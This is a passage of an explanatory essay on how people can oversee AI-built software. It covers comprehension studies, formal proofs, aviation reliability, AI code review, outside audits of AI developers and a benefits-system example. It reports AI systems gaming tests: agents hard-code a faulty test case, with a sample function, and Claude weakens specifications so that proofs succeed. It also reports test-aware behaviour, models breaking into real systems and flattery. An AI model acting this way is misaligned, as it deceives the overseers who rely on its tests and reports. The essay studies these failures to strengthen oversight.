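Other developers report similar experiences. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions by people who work in software. It found that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until someone has to change or explain the code. Practitioners reported harder debugging, scattered knowledge and lower productivity. They suggested keeping changes small enough to review and not accepting a change until somebody can explain it.

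The review cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding," and people who use these phrases tend to be worried already. Many of the accounts were responses to Storey, who co-wrote the review, though the team left out posts that only repeated her position.

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 others at work. In the survey, 93 percent agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterward. One such case was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how much of their code they didn't understand. Developers at all levels of seniority understood code better if they had written it or if it followed their team's shared conventions. OpenAI's strict layers may therefore help people as well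 as agents.

### Experiments on understanding

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much understanding people lose when they don't write the code themselves, in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each participant received three short Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They did one by hand and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in both of the participant's programs and in a ready-made program for the third task, and asked the participant to find them. Participants didn't know until then that the study was about understanding.

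| Code | Planted errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People found about 11 percent more errors in code they had written by hand than in code they had produced with the chatbot, and they finished checking it about 20 percent sooner, a difference of half a minute. But the chatbot cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. Participants who copied the most from the task description into the chat, and from the chat into their code, did worst at finding errors, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

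The experiment probably understates what happens in a software factory. Each task involved a single function, and the test followed soon afterward, when participants still remembered much of the code. They reported finding 59 percent of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the chatbot's code. The model was small and could not run code itself, so participants had to read and combine its answers. Engineers at StrongDM, however, write a description and never look at the code, so they are closer to the participants who saw a program for the first time.

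A stronger model might change the results in either direction. It would need fewer corrections, so people would learn less about its code, but it might also write code that is easier to follow. One participant said human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unfamiliar program as an example, although an AI model had written it.

Oertel and colleagues report that other experiments had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI assistance. Those with assistance scored lower on a quiz afterward, especially if they had let the AI write the code. The quiz tested how well people had learned something new, so the result may apply less to experienced developers working with tools they already know.

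Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and people who worked without it. But the study had only 21 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants who let AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to understand the code or apply what they had learned to new tasks. Relying on AI may have caused this, or weaker programmers may rely on it more.

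Balepur and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing agents. They had 54 students build a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent. The students with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their own code and what it was for. Qiao and colleagues (2026), who studied 15 people working on an existing program, found that an AI assistant improved their performance without improving their understanding. The people who checked its work often understood more.

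Together, these results make it likely that people understand less of their code when they delegate more of the work. But they measure only what individuals know soon after a task, so they don't show whether a team that delegates for years ends up unable to change its product, which is Storey's main concern.

### The case for not reading

Some experienced programmers think reading code is overrated. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, announced that he read none of the code his agents wrote and relied on tests and quality checks instead. Seemann (2026) first wondered how anyone could then know whether the code was correct, but argues in *Releasing AI-generated software* that reading never guaranteed this, because programmers misjudge even their own code and reviewers miss errors. He thinks an AI-driven process only has to be better than people, not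 perfect, though he doesn't claim that it already is better. Martin had partly retreated from his approach by the time Seemann wrote.

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues supports Seemann's point. People who had just written a short program, and knew it contained planted errors, still missed about one error in nine. A reviewer reading hundreds of lines of someone else's code would surely miss more. Tests also have the advantage that a computer can repeat them after every change.

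But tests catch faults only in the cases somebody thought to test. Seemann himself says that the most common mistake in testing is a missing test. Anyone who read the two-line program that lets Ana open the payroll file would see that it lets everyone in, even if no test covered other users. Reading and testing catch different faults, so a team that stops reading code needs to do more than add tests. StrongDM's hidden scenarios and Twill's planted errors are attempts to make tests harder for bad code to pass.

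Storey's critics can also point out that agents explain code on demand. Six participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they already used AI to help them understand code. A programmer can also still read code that nobody has read before when something goes wrong, which makes it less opaque than a language model's weights. But reading it could take a long time. People needed twice as long to check an unfamiliar function as one they had written themselves, and a million lines of unfamiliar code contain many functions that affect one another.

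In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) thinks agents can do much of the code review, but that every change still needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it. Two years earlier, he had advised programmers to review every line that AI wrote. Seemann adds a legal reason for naming such a person. A court can't imprison a model, but it can punish whoever approved the release if the software does serious harm.

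### Whose understanding is it?

Suppose an online shop holds some orders for a day, and nobody on the staff knows why. An agent reads the code and answers within a minute that a fraud check delays first orders above $500. It can predict which orders will wait, explain the delay and raise the limit to $800 without breaking anything. The staff and the agent together have the three abilities that make up understanding, so it seems odd to say the shop doesn't understand its software.

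The definition of cognitive debt that Tavantzis and colleagues use is compatible with this view because it compares the understanding the work requires with the understanding *available* to a person or team. They point out that one person's ignorance is not necessarily a problem if the team can get the knowledge when it needs it. They were thinking of knowledge held by colleagues, but an agent can often supply it faster. The crew of the USS *Palau* also did part of its thinking outside anyone's head.

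An agent differs from a knowledgeable colleague, though, because the staff have to judge its answers and may have no independent knowledge to judge them by. They can check part of the explanation by placing test orders for $400 and $600 and seeing which one waits. If the agent adds that the law requires the delay, test orders can't confirm that, so somebody has to know the law or look it up. Storey cites Shaw and Nave (2026), who found that people who accept AI answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. In Balepur's experiment, the students who used an agent would have been less able to judge its explanations than those who used a chatbot.

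An agent's understanding may also be shorter-lived. A veteran engineer remembers why her team rejected a design three years ago, whereas Codex must work this out from the files each session. OpenAI is in effect testing whether good records and a capable reader can replace that memory. Five months of success is encouraging, but the compiler in Naur's account lost the benefit of its original design over about ten years.

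The shop could also lose access to the agent. Its supplier might raise the price, withdraw the model or release a version that behaves differently, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. Employees usually leave one at a time, so colleagues can learn from them first, but an organization that relies on one model for everything could lose its expertise on all its software at once.

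A team could probably switch to another company's model if its code and records are in ordinary files. StrongDM has released one of its tools, Attractor, as three documents that describe it in detail, with no code, and invites users to have their own agents build it. A team whose specifications are good enough for agents to build from depends much less on any one model.

An agent's understanding therefore counts as the organization's in roughly the same way as an outside accountant's understanding does. A restaurant can handle its taxes well without an employee who knows tax law, but someone there has to notice suspicious answers, keep the records another accountant would need, and sign the return. The owner could find out how much the restaurant depends on its accountant by giving the books to a different one for a month. Similarly, a software team could assign a real change to another company's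 agent, or to its own engineers working without an agent, and see how long they take and what breaks.

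## Overseeing systems that no person understands

The people who approve or are responsible for AI-built systems rarely have time to understand every part. They can still have good reasons to trust a system, such as a proof that it does what they asked, a long record of use, review by other AI systems or an assessment by outsiders.

### Proof against a statement people can read

Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal proof, tried to find out how much one person can safely delegate if a machine checks every proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed five long-running Claude agents for five weeks. They produced a compiler, a program for running several tasks at once, and a chip design that includes a small processor. Hickey reviewed none of the proofs, and the agents wrote all of the chip's hardware code except what automatic tools generated.

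Hickey writes an objective in ordinary English, and the agents look for contradictions and omissions in it and interview him about what he wants. Together they settle the requirements and the conditions for success before any building starts. The agents then return an implementation, a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification, and tests. They also return "certificates," which restate the specification in simpler terms. Lean confirms that each certificate follows from the specification.

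Suppose a specification sets a housing benefit at $900 a month minus half of a family's earnings. One certificate might state that no family receives more than $900. An official can understand this faster than the full specification, and it states only what the agents proved. But if the specification also stops payments to anyone with a foreign address, the certificate is still true, and an official who reads only the certificates may never learn of that rule.

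In Hickey's method, people therefore still have to say what they want and read what the agents proved. Agents must not weaken a statement to make its proof succeed, which Claude sometimes did while writing the Axon compiler. Only Hickey could take irreversible steps, such as submitting the chip for manufacture.

The method still took a lot of his time. Over just under five days near the end of the project, he worked with the agents for about 37 hours, or nearly eight hours a day. The proof checker and the agents' checks on one another caught about 250 design errors during the mathematical part of the project, and no incorrect proof entered the record. But many other kinds of error are possible. The project once measured how much verification added to the cost of the work, then withdrew the figure the same day because another run changed it by a factor of 52.

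The proofs also cover only part of the chip. In the design that Hickey first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from designs checked in Lean, and agents wrote the hardware code for the rest. He expects the first physical chip in May 2027. He does not claim that other people could do the same. This kind of assurance fails mainly when a formal statement misses what people meant, and an expert who has spent decades reading such statements is more likely to notice that than a benefits official is.

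### A long record and small changes

Few AI-built systems come with such a proof, and neither do airliners. Regulators require each critical system in an airliner to average a billion hours between failures, which no affordable test can demonstrate. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, asks in the paper *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and the book *Rational Accidents* (2024) how anyone can justifiably trust such machines.

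The official method is to test the parts and multiply their failure rates, which assumes that the parts fail independently. But a flock of birds can hit both engines at once, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the plane. Downer argues that nobody can rule out such linked failures well enough to justify a figure of one in a billion. Still, airliners have flown enough hours to check that figure against their actual record, and the record supports it.

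His explanation is that regulators really rely on the record of earlier airliners. Each new model differs little from its predecessors, so their record is good evidence about it. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. Investigators also spend years finding the causes of crashes, and engineers then correct the designs. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the corners of their rectangular windows, and later airliners have had rounded ones. These lessons apply to new models only because the designs stay similar.

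Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which departed radically from earlier designs. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. He may be right, but one crash is weak evidence. Even if the true rate had been one crash per million flights, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 5 percent.

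He doubts that other industries can copy aviation's success. The world had only about 400 nuclear power reactors in 2011, and their designs varied so much that one reactor's record was little guide to another's. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, so a model can build up an enormous record within weeks, but its developer soon replaces it with one that may behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

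Learning from failures is also harder than in aviation. Aircraft engineers can redesign a window that fails, but interpretability researchers can't yet trace most of a model's mistakes to a part that engineers could redesign.

The software that an AI system maintains can be much more stable than the AI system itself. An agency can keep a payment program that has worked for years and have AI agents change it in small steps. The program's record then remains good evidence about the parts that no change affects. But a change that looks harmless can affect a distant step, as Fogbank's makers discovered. The agency can also keep using one version of a model for as long as the supplier offers it, but it gives up the improvements in later versions.

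A product's safety record reflects how people build it as well as how it is designed. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight, an accident that Downer discusses in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Millions of safe flights by similar planes were no evidence that workers had put the bolts in this one.

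### Review by other AI agents

Companies that rely on small changes still need someone to examine each change, and many now give that job to AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another's work.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong. Suppose the task is to add up prices, but a test expects 2 and 3 to make 6. An agent can pass it like this:

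```
def total(prices):
    if prices == [2, 3]:
        return 6
    return sum(prices)
```

The instructions prohibited such tricks and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could also submit correct code and fail the test.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96 to 68 percent.

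Vaid then had another copy of the model review the submissions. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A reviewer can therefore catch a bad change without stopping the next agent from learning from it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the file would help.

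Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. When the file contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after one warning.

These rates may not apply to ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task had a faulty test that honest code could not pass. The results also varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem reached 30 percent within a few rounds, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

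Vaid's reviewer recognized this kind of cheat almost every time, so the experiment is not evidence that a reviewer misses the same faults as the writer. But two reviewers can share blind spots. If each misses 100 of 1,000 faulty changes, about 10 get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but all 100 do when they miss exactly the same faults.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because copies of a model can share some weaknesses, just as one flock of birds can stop two engines. Suppose no copy can detect 50 of the 1,000 faults, and each copy misses another 50 by chance. A second copy would reduce the number of missed faults from 100 to about 53, but even a hundred more copies could not reduce it below 50.

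An overseer should therefore want reviewers that fail in different ways. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may be less independent than the compilers. A team can measure the overlap by planting faults in its code and recording which ones each reviewer misses. A proof checker, a test on real data or a person who knows the law may add more than another model, because each works differently from a model.

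### Assessment by outsiders

A company's own reviewers may also share its interests, which is one reason to bring in outsiders. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

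They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk, and after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Tests in particular provide weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognizes them, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may do so more often than the company believes.

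People who trust a model because its capabilities are limited have to reassess that trust as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

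Outside assessors also know only what a company lets them see. The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR saw much more for its November assessment of research speed. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it did not want to help competitors. METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers could not judge that evidence themselves.

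Even so, outside review can help uncover problems that a company missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

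Governments are starting to require or encourage outside checks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31.

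The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see and who can replace them. AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors could favor lenient ones, as banks could with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. METR avoided part of this problem by evaluating Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay, but Anthropic could still review and edit the text (METR, 2026). Confirming that a company followed its safety procedures is also much easier than confirming that the procedures are good enough.

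### Should people have to understand?

None of these grounds for trust guarantees that anyone understands the system, and some researchers want to require that someone does. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, works on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) worries that AI can now produce persuasive safety cases that nobody understands, not even the people who sign them. Psychologists have found that people often think they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

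Bloomfield proposes that each important decision come with an "Understanding Basis," a written argument that the available understanding is good enough for that decision. It would identify the assumptions and simplifications behind the decision, the evidence for it and the remaining doubts. Each person responsible would also write a "Personal Understanding Statement" explaining what they understand and why that is enough for their role.

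A person could have AI write these documents too, so Bloomfield suggests ways to test reviewers. An examiner might show them a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw, ask them to retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or take away their AI tools and see whether they can still defend their decision. He also recommends "designed friction," deliberate pauses and questions that make it harder to approve something without thinking. The proposal is at an early stage, and nobody has tested it in trials.

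Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, accept in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that AI can produce reliable results that people don't understand. They argue that even when people can no longer improve a result, they still need understanding to decide what they want, govern shared choices and satisfy their curiosity. They conclude that engineers should specify at the outset who needs to understand what, and why.

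Zhu and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to let people learn while releases continue. If an AI system repairs a fault and the repair passes its checks, the company can release it immediately. Meanwhile, an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate copy and tries other repairs. The engineer needs to understand the fault only before the next decision that depends on that understanding. This could reduce the company's cognitive debt without delaying every release. Zhu and colleagues concede that managers may postpone the learning forever unless someone is responsible for it. They illustrate the approach with two hypothetical cases and have not measured whether it works.

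Such requirements could eliminate much of AI's benefit. During the five days Hickey measured, his agents made 1,376 changes and added 56,951 lines of Lean. If he had spent all of his 37 hours reading, he would have had 98 seconds for each change. Hickey argues that one person can direct so much work only because nobody has to review the proofs. Slowing the work can also cause harm, for example if a hospital waits a month for a security repair while its engineers study the code.

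This objection is convincing against a rule that someone must understand every line, but Bloomfield and Zhu don't propose one. Hickey himself spent his time on the objectives, the designs and the statements that the agents proved. A sensible rule would require whoever approves a change to be able to say what it is for, whom it could hurt and how to reverse it, and would demand more when mistakes are serious or hard to undo. This would still slow some work. An organization that learns how a system works only after release has to accept that an emergency may come first.

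### A change to a benefits system

Suppose a state pays a housing benefit to 200,000 families. A family with no earnings gets $900 a month, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar the family earns until it reaches zero:

benefit = $900 − 0.50 × earnings

A new law lowers the 50 cents to 40 cents. An AI agent changes the program, and every test passes, including some the agent wrote.

A family that earns $1,000 a month should now get $500 instead of $400. The benefit used to reach zero at earnings of $1,800. Under the new law it reaches zero at $2,250, so families who earn between those amounts qualify for the first time. Suppose an older part of the program discards applications from anyone who earns more than $1,800, and the agent did not notice. The agent's new formula is correct, but the newly eligible families get nothing. A parallel run on last month's payments would not reveal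 the mistake, because none of these families received a payment last month.

The official in charge could approve the change for everyone if she had evidence about the whole path from application to payment. Before the agent started, someone who knows the law should have written down what the change must do, including who becomes eligible. The team could then submit a test application for every whole-dollar income from $0 to $3,000. That takes only 3,001 applications and would expose the old limit. Rules that combine income with family size, rent and disability may create too many cases to test, and a proof would then be worth the effort.

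She should also see a comparison of the old and new programs on last month's records, showing that each family's benefit rises by exactly a tenth of its earnings. Finally, she needs to know that her staff can restore the old program, and that at least one of them can correctly predict the new payments for a few unusual families without asking the agent.

A limited release makes more sense if some evidence can come only from real use. Perhaps the agent also had to change how the program sends payments to banks, and nobody has a full specification of how every bank's system will respond. The state could pay 2,000 randomly chosen families through the new program and check each payment against a separate calculation. If all 2,000 are correct, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15 percent on the error rate, which could still mean up to 300 wrong payments among 200,000 families. A trial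 of 20,000 families with no errors would lower that to 30. Staff should also deliberately include families with rare circumstances, since a random sample may miss them. Waiting also hurts the other families, who get the old, lower amount until the state can pay them the difference.

The official should refuse the change if the comparison shows that 40 families would get less. The new law can't reduce anyone's benefit, so something is wrong, even though 40 is a tiny share of 200,000. The agent might explain that the old program had been overpaying these families. That could be true, but somebody has to check it against the families' records before the state cuts their income. She should also refuse if the agent altered an existing test without a reason she can confirm, or if the change would delete records that her staff need to reverse it. Approval from five more copies of the same agent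 or a favorable outside assessment of the model should not change her mind, because neither explains why the 40 families would get less.
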